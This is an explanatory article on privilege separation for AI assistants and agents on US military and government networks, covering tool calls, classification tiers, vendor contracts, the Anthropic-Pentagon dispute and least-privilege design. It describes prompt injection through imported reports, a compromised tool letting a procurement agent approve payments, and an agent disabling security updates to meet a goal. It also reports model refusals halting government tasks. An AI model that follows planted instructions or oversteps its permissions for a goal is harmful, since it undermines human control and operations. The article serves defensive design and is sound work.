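# Privilege Separation for AI Assistants on Military and Government Networks

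## What assistants, agents and classified networks are

Privilege separation is a way of building software so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few permissions. Armed forces and government departments now face this design problem because they are giving staff general-purpose language models on networks that hold secrets and are used to move money and supplies and to send orders. If one model can read and act on everything, a single misleading document or mistake can cause it to misuse all of that power.

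An assistant, in this setting, is a general-purpose language model that staff use through a chat interface, often with access to files and tools. One example is ChatGPT Mil, which the US Defense Department launched on August 31, 2026, for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). It runs on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform that 1.7 million people had used by September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

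### The parts of an assistant

The model at the centre of an assistant takes in text and produces more text. Its context is all the text it takes in to produce its next output. The rest of the assistant is ordinary software that adds material to the context or carries out actions specified in the model's output.

The context includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far. In retrieval, the software searches a store of documents and copies the matching passages into the context, so that the model can answer from files it never saw in training. Memory works similarly, with notes that the software saved from earlier sessions. Tools are other programs that the model can request, such as a mail client or a stock database. Their descriptions and results also go into the context. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains that the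 company's software inserts the descriptions into the system message, the part of the context that holds the operator's instructions.

An officer's request, a colleague's email and a foreign press report can therefore appear together in the same text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warn in their joint guidance on agents that feeding tool results and memory into the context greatly enlarges the attack surface. They advise that a system take each source's trust level into account.

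### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a logistics officer asks an assistant how many water pumps a depot has in stock. The exchange runs through five steps:

1. The application, which is the software between the officer and the model, sends the model the question and a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model outputs a structured request instead of an answer. It names the stock-search tool and fills in two arguments, "water pump" and the name of the depot.
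3. The application reads the request and runs the search.
4. The application sends the model the question again, together with the model's own request and the search result.
5. The model writes an answer for the officer, or outputs another request.

OpenAI describes the same sequence using a weather query. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The third step is therefore the one that matters for security, because the application runs the search with whatever permissions it holds and can refuse to run it. Aalto University's course material *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* has the application inspect and validate the request at this step, before it executes anything.

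Developers can also limit a model's options before it calls a tool. OpenAI lets an application restrict the model to a subset of its tools, or to none, for a given request. It also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the code already has. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, for example, the code should supply the order number for the refund, not the model. OpenAI presents this as advice on accuracy, but it also limits the model's authority, because a model that can't choose the order number can't refund another customer's order.

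The customer does not always control the third step. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's application is usually notified of such a call only after it has finished. An agency that wants to check every call needs to know where each tool runs as well as what it does.

Tools also differ in whether they change anything outside the model. A search returns data and leaves the database as it was. Sending an email or updating a record has what programmers call a side effect, a change that happens whether or not anyone reads the model's final answer.

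### When an assistant becomes an agent

An agent is an assistant that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools with little human input between them. It repeats the five steps above in a loop. According to Anthropic, the application keeps running tools and returning results as long as the model's output contains further requests, and stops when the model produces a final answer or reaches some other limit.

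An agent differs from a plain assistant in degree. The system is an assistant with tools if the officer sees and approves each request, and an agent if the officer approves only the goal and the system then makes twenty tool calls. The model and tools may be identical, and a developer can turn the assistant into an agent by removing a confirmation screen.

Goals also tend to be less specific than questions. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal, which leaves the agent to choose the steps. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a task. A loose goal can go wrong even without an attacker. In the guidance's example, an agent told to keep a system running as long as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart.

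### The networks and their tiers

The German broadcaster DW explains that the US government sorts classified information into three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Defense Department keeps separate networks for different levels.

NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries unclassified work such as ordinary email and gives staff protected access to the public internet. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information up to secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret material and "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that only people admitted to a particular compartment may see. It began as a core network for military intelligence. By 2019 some staff were doing all their daily work on it to avoid switching between it and SIPRNet, according to the Defense Department's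 *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer put its users at over a million.

Electronic Design (2023) describes the "air gap", the physical isolation of a secure network from the internet and other unsecured networks. Information still has to cross this gap, because analysts on a secret network need news and allies send reports. Approved devices and services, known as cross-domain solutions, move selected data between networks of different classification. Text that outsiders wrote therefore reaches the secure network every day, even though the air gap keeps them from connecting to it.

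Cloud services have their own scale, called impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines four in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control, and level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems, and level 6 covers classified information up to secret. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because DISA merged them into neighbouring levels without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported at the time.

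The guide does not define Level 7 and leaves out all missions above secret. DISA deleted a section on clouds for such missions "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Officials use the term anyway. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

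| Network | Highest classification | Nearest impact level |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRNet | Unclassified, including controlled information | 5 (also 2 and 4) |
| SIPRNet | Secret | 6 |
| JWICS | Top secret, with compartments | 7, by informal usage |

Networks and impact levels match only approximately, because a network is a set of connections and an impact level is a grade for a cloud service. Assistants are moving to more restricted networks and higher impact levels. GenAI.mil began with sensitive but unclassified data, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* quotes an official on plans to extend it to levels 6 and 7. Harper reported that another official told a conference in September 2026 that the most advanced commercial models would go onto SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs, which restrict access even more tightly.

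DISA grades a service by the kind of information it holds and the harm that would result if someone stole that information, corrupted it or cut off access to it. A service graded 6 may hold secret files, but the grade does not determine whether an assistant on that service may email those files to someone.

### Consequential authority

The permissions that matter most are those that grant consequential authority, which is the power to do something outside the conversation that is damaging or hard to reverse. Five kinds of this authority recur on government networks.

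The first is releasing information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot of AI-aided tools for deciding how to classify information. If the pilot succeeds, the system is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials could make. The case for it looks strong, because the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and has often over-classified information. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed that automation could help but pointed out that it could also produce wrong classifications faster. He also noted that an adversary can piece together a secret from several releases that are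 each harmless alone.

Approving payments and changing records often go together. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. The boundary between the low-risk tool and the agent's financial permissions has failed, and the organisation loses control of its spending. The attack also takes longer to detect because the audit logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

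Reconfiguring a network is the fourth kind, and the US Army is building agents for work close to it. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that Army Cyber Command has trained agents for roles such as network analyst, first in an isolated test environment and then inside the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them before the next task. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that so far none of the agents had strayed, but this is the command's own account of an effort that began only in April 2026. He also said that the plan is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", which means that the agents' authority is meant to grow.

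An assistant can feed a targeting process without being able to fire a weapon. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a product that gives a commander a set of options. An assistant that only writes text can hold consequential authority if people act on the text quickly and have little time to check it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks until security practice matures. Few tasks on a secret network are non-sensitive, yet the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, issued in May 2026 under the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, announces AI on levels 6 and 7 for "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations". The announcement concerns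 models in general and does not commit the department to using agents in every role.

### An assistant with six tools

In an invented example, a headquarters runs an assistant on a secret network for its logistics staff. The assistant has six tools. Three are for reading. One searches shared files, another searches the user's own mailbox, and the third searches news and partner reports that the headquarters has imported from other networks. A fourth tool drafts documents. The last two take actions, one by sending messages and the other by submitting supply requests to the depot. The reading tools search only data stored inside the network, so a search sends nothing out. The assistant keeps no memory between sessions.

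A draft stays on the screen until a person does something with it, so the drafting tool opens no route by itself. Three reading tools and two acting tools give 3 × 2 = 6 routes from something read to something done. Each of them has an honest use:

| What the assistant reads | Send a message | Submit a supply request |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Send a unit its maintenance schedule | Order the parts on that schedule |
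| User's mailbox | Answer a colleague's question | Order what a unit asked for by email |
| Imported news and partner reports | Warn a planner that a bridge has closed | Order extra fuel after a report of a damaged pipeline |

The dangers differ from cell to cell. A message based on shared files may reveal secret details to someone who has no right to see them. A supply request based on an imported report lets an author outside the headquarters, perhaps a hostile one, influence what the depot ships. That author might plant a prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as instructions although its source has no right to instruct it. Even without an attacker, an error in the report could send fuel to the wrong place.

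One action can also draw on several sources. The assistant might read a partner report, search the shared files because of something in the report, and then send a message containing what it found. Each step in such a sequence follows one of the six routes.

If the headquarters closes all six routes, the assistant can only search and draft, but if it leaves them all open all the time, every document the assistant reads can affect everything it does. For anything in between, someone or something has to decide which routes are open and when. The model could judge each case as it comes, or developers could write fixed rules into the application. The logistics officer could approve every message and every order, or the official who accepts the risk of running the system could rule out a route before anyone logs in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that designers or operators,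 not the agent, should determine when an action needs human approval. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because a permission that was safe then may not be safe after the assistant has read a stranger's text.

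## What has been bought and on what terms

The headquarters assistant with six tools is hypothetical, and most of what the Defense Department has bought has less access. Staff use its largest purchase, GenAI.mil, mainly to chat with commercial models about documents. Other models run on classified networks, closer to operations, and the terms of their sale led to two lawsuits in 2026.

### What runs where

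| Date | What arrived | Level |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, through partner companies' platforms | Includes classified work |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini | 5 |
| May 1, 2026 | Agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | 6 and 7 |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok, on GenAI.mil | 5 |

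Harper reported that all five of the main armed services have adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI system. In a January memorandum, the Navy made the platform mandatory for generative AI work with controlled unclassified information and told commands to move to it by April 30 (Military Times, 2026).

Adding a model to GenAI.mil can take months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) is dated February 9, but ChatGPT Mil went live nearly seven months later. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. Grok became available the same day, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

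Anthropic came first on the classified side. US intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in summer 2025, but that only Claude was then part of classified work, through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

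The eight agreements of May 2026 were meant to widen that choice. The companies are to provide resources for putting their products on levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. But DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on the classified networks, and the department's spokespersons did not answer its questions. Models from at least two of the new suppliers were in use by September, when Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, compared users' opinions of ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, Palantir's data and targeting system. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to Harper.

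The user figures for GenAI.mil all come from the department and are not fully consistent. The Department of War gave a total of over 1.3 million people in May. By July 2 the total was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On September 22 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, also gave 1.7 million and said that about half a million people seemed to use the tools nearly every day. Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more than two million users in a single week. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever logged in, so Mazol was probably repeating the July figure. Either way, the growth is large compared with the roughly 80,000 people in the department who, according to Mazol, were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump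 administration.

### What the department counts as an agent

In its May announcement, the Department of War said staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil in five months. In April an official had put the number at 100,000. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous official with access to the platform who complained in September, "I can't build agents." The official also said that GenAI.mil was not integrated into the inbox and offered no access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

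These accounts are hard to reconcile. In July the department's own trainers were teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents, according to a photo caption that Nextgov published. The official's user account may have lacked a feature that others had, but more likely people mean different things by "agent". ChatGPT Mil, for instance, offers custom GPTs, which are saved versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use the product for repeatable jobs such as filling out travel forms. The May count predates ChatGPT Mil, so it must refer to things that staff made with the earlier tools, but many of those were probably similar. Even 200,000 agents would mean one for every six or seven people who had ever tried the platform. That rate is believable for saved templates, but much less so for software that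 plans and carries out a series of actions by itself.

Without an API, staff can't connect GenAI.mil to a supply database or a payment system. Without access to email inboxes, it can't read a stranger's email or send a reply. Nobody has yet built most of the connections that would let the platform act on what it reads, and their absence is a protection that will last only until someone builds them. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. The official who complained to Vincent also thought there was "a vision to get there".

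Of the reported products, the agentic targeting tool that Tucker wrote about in June 2026 comes closest to consequential authority. It is meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds", and the commander then chooses. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges describe a fully autonomous system, in which a model identifies a target, decides that the criteria for attack are satisfied and launches the strike. The commander's judgment separates the two. If the options arrive in seconds but each takes half an hour to check, the commander has to give up either the speed or the checking.

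### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began with GenAI.mil in fall 2025, when the department told Anthropic that putting Claude on the platform required Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, which had always been part of its terms for the department. Those terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

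Anthropic gave a separate reason for each limit. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose.

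The department's objection was about command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026, that their concerns were "understandable" but that the department had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier that might object halfway through an operation, but there is little evidence that Anthropic would do so. The district court found no sign that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and no one disputed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei,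 had told the department he did not object to the use in question.

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a step DefenseScoop describes as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the department. Hegseth announced the designation that day and also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

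The department relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The first statute, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing beforehand and had misused the statute. The judge gave weight to an email about the draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, which said, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

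The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. This broader wording is easier to apply to an American company that openly builds refusals into its model. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once, and that the argument over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. In the majority's view, the department was entitled to exclude Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and had done so for that reason rather than for the company's opinions about AI regulation.

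The two courts disagreed mainly about what the facts meant. One of the refusals occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The district court treated it as a glitch that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix, while the appeals judges saw such refusals as evidence of risk. CCIA, a computer industry association, called the result of the appeals ruling "troubling" for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

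That ruling may not stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

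The department began moving its classified work from Anthropic to other vendors without waiting for the courts. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of that work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

### Limits in a contract and limits in software

The word "restriction" covered several different things in this dispute. The differences show up when someone tries to do what the restriction forbids:

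| Kind of limit | Where it sits | What happens when someone tries |
|---|---|---|
| Term of use | The contract | The model may well do the task, and the vendor can complain if it finds out |
| Trained refusal | The model | The model tends to decline, on any network |
| Vendor's safeguard | Software around the model | The commercial version of Claude can intervene, but on Claude Gov the safeguard only records a risk score |
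| Access control | The customer's application and network | The request fails |

Anthropic's two red lines were terms of use. The district court describes the policy for the department's work as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The company also could not directly see how the department used the model. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to search the records of millions of Americans, the contract would have forbidden the search, but whether it went ahead would have depended on how the model responded and whether the department had given it access to the records.

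"Lawful operational use" is also a contract term. It determines who chooses the purposes, but it doesn't give a model permission to open a file or send a message. A department that has bought a model for every lawful purpose can still limit it to read-only access to one folder. Similarly, a contract that prohibits many uses can still leave a logistics assistant able to read every mailbox on the network. The customer therefore has to divide an assistant's authority separately from negotiating its terms of use, whichever side wins in court.

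Customers also write rules about use. The Navy authorizes GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information but forbids staff to enter personally identifiable or health information, according to Military Times. The rule alone can't stop the model from receiving a medical record that a sailor pastes in.

### What a vendor can do on a closed network

A vendor that could reach a running model remotely would be the most privileged party on the system, since it could change the model for every user at once. Michael assumed that Anthropic had this access. In the four-page memorandum behind the first designation, he wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

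Anthropic presented contrary evidence, which the government did not rebut. The district court found that the company's role ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. A deployed model is static, so the kind of drift Michael described can't happen unless someone replaces the model. An update means installing a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test first. Anthropic also can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov records. By the time of the August ruling, the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access.

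A vendor's main power over a model comes before delivery, when it trains the model and any flaw or hidden bias can enter the product. The department's tests compare a model's answers with baselines and human responses, which should catch many faults, but no finite set of test prompts can cover everything a model might do. Michael's concern about a "black box" is reasonable to that extent. It applies just as much to the companies that replaced Anthropic, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

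Vendors can also decline to supply the next version, so the department buys from several at once, including makers of open models. An open model offers some protection because a customer with its own copy can keep running it whatever the maker decides. With more suppliers, though, the department relies on more parties before delivery, among them the cloud companies that host the models and contractors such as Palantir that build them into other software.

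The public terms for ChatGPT Mil are less detailed. According to Fortune (2026), data stays within the product's own environment and isn't used to train OpenAI's models. These limits protect the staff's prompts, but they don't determine who decides when to install a new version or who could switch the service off.

### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have bought similar tools, and several quickly lost access to one. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, announced an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. On February 27, 2026, within hours of the president's order, it told agencies that it would suspend all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for them. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the Treasury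 had removed the models by the end of the following week.

The military's classified systems took far longer. The department allowed 180 days for removal and still had about a tenth of its classified work to move after more than six months. Agencies can shut off a separate service with a firewall rule, but they have to rebuild and retest software that has a model embedded in it. Michael himself said the department's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. The government, not the vendor, cut off the supply. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition if the department chose another company.

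The break was never complete. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, according to news reports that the district court cites. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

### The case for speed

Hegseth issued the Department of War's AI strategy, which calls for adopting AI quickly and widely, on January 9, 2026. He had taken the same position earlier, at the launch of GenAI.mil, saying in remarks the department published, "We are pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence". Several separate claims support this position, some stronger than others.

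One argument for speed is that rivals will exploit any delay. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to deploy new capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt", and Graham reported that Stanley answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by warning against "unilateral disarmament". This is a good argument for getting capable models to staff soon, but a weaker one for giving them broad permissions on the first day, because a rival also benefits if an assistant on a secret network follows instructions planted in a document. On the same day as the eight agreements, Australian, American and other allied cyber agencies published joint guidance on agents that recommends starting with low-risk tasks.

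Officials also argue that the old ways of working are dangerous. The October memo on classification described outdated procedures as "endangering" the department's mission, DefenseScoop reported. The May announcement credited GenAI.mil with cutting many tasks "from months to days", but it didn't identify the tasks, so nobody outside can tell whether the results were as good. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to work in the department, broadly agrees with the officials. She told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper" and that the move to more models on classified networks was overdue. But she also said that the tools would have no real effect at scale unless the department trained users against automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to machines.

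Another claim is that the best models are commercial and that the lead changes too often for the department to depend on one company. The department's experience with Anthropic supports this. Having several vendors protects it when one falls behind or leaves, and Kahn thinks that comparing models also teaches users where the models fail. But having several vendors does not limit what any one model can do. If eight models work through the same application with the same permissions, a planted instruction needs to mislead only the one that reads it. Stanley told the same September conference that the department lacked computing capacity and had to make sure its models were "the right size and scope and shape" for their tasks. His concern was cost, but an assistant with a narrower job also needs fewer permissions.

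The most disputed claim is that no supplier should stand between the military and a lawful use of its tools. The strategy directs officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The claim is strong on the question of who should decide, because voters can hold a government to account in ways they can't hold a software company. Amodei has also publicly accepted that the department makes military decisions. But a use can be lawful and still be beyond what a model does reliably. The law may permit a commander to strike a particular vehicle, for example, but the model may misidentify it, and the company that built the model may know more than the buyer about when it fails. The department can take that knowledge seriously without giving any vendor a veto, by testing each model on the particular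 job and denying it access to systems the job doesn't require.

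## Least privilege and privilege separation

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), included least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires, among eight design principles for computer security. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered principles that would make flaws rarer and less harmful. They meant the principles as warnings. If a design breaks one, its builders should make sure that they have dealt with the problem or that it doesn't matter.

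### Five ideas with similar names

Least privilege means that every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was to limit the damage from accidents. A program with few permissions can do little damage when it goes wrong, whatever the cause. The rule also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to examine after someone has misused a permission.

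Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so an intruder has to deceive or corrupt both holders. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

Complete mediation means, in their words, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify who is behind each request. Its designers should also be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the permission. Identification is the hard part with an assistant. The depot's software receives an order from the logistics officer's session, but the sentence that led the model to place the order may have come from a foreign news report.

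Privilege separation divides a program into parts with different permissions. The part exposed to untrusted input has few permissions and must request anything beyond them from another part. Separation of privilege, despite the similar name, is a different principle that requires more than one key or approval for an action. A system can follow either principle without the other, because a two-key lock doesn't divide a program that holds both keys, and a well-divided program may still act on one person's approval.

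Separation of duties concerns people and is older than computers. In a well-run accounts office, the clerk who orders goods doesn't also approve the invoice. Separated duties always involve at least two parties, who may act weeks apart and in different systems. This differs from a lock with two keys, such as a card and a password, because one person can hold both keys.

At the invented headquarters with the six-tool assistant, a large fuel order could involve all five:

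| Idea | What it settles | Applied to the fuel order |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | How much the assistant may do | It can submit orders but can't edit stock records |
| Separation of privilege | How many keys one action needs | The depot releases the fuel only after two officers enter codes |
| Complete mediation | When software checks permission | The application checks every order, including the tenth of the day |
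| Privilege separation | Which part of the program holds the permission | The part that reads imported reports can't submit orders |
| Separation of duties | Who handles which step | The officer who orders the fuel doesn't sign for its delivery |

### How OpenSSH divides a login

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over the internet. Its server has to read messages from anyone who connects, including people with no account. It also has to do things that the Unix operating system reserves for the superuser, the account that controls the whole machine. In the old design, a single process did both jobs, so one programming error in the code that read messages could give a stranger control of the machine.

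Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between two processes. The monitor keeps the superuser's powers. The worker handles all the network traffic and starts with almost no powers at all, under an otherwise unused identity and inside an empty directory that it can't write to or leave. A login then goes as follows:

1. A visitor connects, and the monitor starts a worker for that connection.
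2. The worker sets up encryption. To prove the server's identity it needs a digital signature, so it asks the monitor for one. The monitor returns the signature and keeps the secret key.
3. The worker passes on the visitor's name and password. The monitor checks them against the password database, which the worker can't open.
4. If the password is right, the worker hands over its records of the session and exits. The monitor starts a new worker with that user's permissions and no others.

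The monitor accepts only the requests allowed at the current stage. It does not check a password before encryption is in place, and it shuts down if it receives a request that isn't allowed.

Provos and colleagues calculated that 67.7 percent of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privilege after the split. The share was about 75 percent for OpenSSH's own code. They changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000, and a typical login took a few thousandths of a second longer. They estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra powers, but they called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Five serious flaws already found in OpenSSH or its libraries provide better evidence. The split would have contained all five, including a compression library flaw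 that an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found.

An attacker who takes over the worker can still waste the machine's resources, open connections to other computers on the local network, or send malformed requests in the hope of finding an error in the monitor. The monitor therefore has to be small enough for people to check line by line.

Developers have to choose where to split a program. MIT lecture notes from 2024 list several options, including by type of data, by user, by how buggy the code is and by how exposed it is to attack. Part of the work can be automated with a tool that Brumley and Song presented in 2004, which splits a program's source code after a programmer has marked a few places in it. All of this depends on knowing in advance what the program does. A login follows a fixed order, so the developers of OpenSSH could list every legitimate request for each stage.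 Several assistant designs copy the split, but an assistant's model chooses the next step, and a list that allows every request a user might reasonably want will also allow many that the user doesn't want.

### The official versions

US agencies apply these ideas through *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its least-privilege control, AC-6, limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access they need for their assigned tasks. An assistant is such a process, so the control already applies to it. NIST also advises agencies to consider creating extra processes, roles and accounts where least privilege requires them.

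Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an agency to list the duties it wants to keep apart and set permissions to match, so that abuse requires collusion. For example, the people who administer access controls shouldn't also administer the audit records. The Department of Education (2025) lists both controls for its moderate- and high-impact systems. But NIST leaves the list of duties blank for each agency to fill in, and the control concerns the duties of individuals. If one officer requests a payment, another approves it, and both delegate their step to the same assistant, they satisfy the control's wording even though a single program handles both steps.

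Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, a person may have access to classified information only if an official has found them eligible (the basis of a security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the information. Saltzer and Schroeder cited need to know as an example of least privilege. A clearance can last for years, but need to know depends on the particular document and the person's current work. Computers can enforce the clearance requirement fairly easily, by giving accounts on a classified network only to people with clearance, but deciding whether someone has a need to know usually requires human judgment.

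The same order directs agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions. Wide sharing keeps agencies from failing colleagues by holding information too tightly, but it relies on each reader to stay within what their job requires.

### Three people with more access than their work needed

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army private who did intelligence work in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified military and diplomatic documents. Many were State Department cables about countries that had nothing to do with the war. Manning could access them because the Defense Department had led a drive to share State Department information more widely after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to trial testimony reported by Courthouse News. The drive produced a database of cables on SIPRNet, the secret-level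 network.

Manning's work required information about Iraq, but no rule limited Manning to reading only that. PBS's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* reported that cross-examination at the court-martial established that it was not improper for Manning to open documents outside the assigned area. In answer to the judge, a witness said analysts were not forbidden to browse SIPRNet in idle hours. A Defense Department official told senators that the priority in Iraq had been "speed and agility" and that the department had knowingly taken the risk of such wide access (Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*).

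Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered two reviews, according to the military news service DVIDS. In March 2011 the Department of Defense told the Senate that the reviews had found units in the field relied too heavily on removable discs and drives, and that the department could do little to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. The department then disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet terminals and set the rest to report every write as it happened (Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011)). It also set up its first formal programme to check compliance with the access rules, and promised stronger user authentication.

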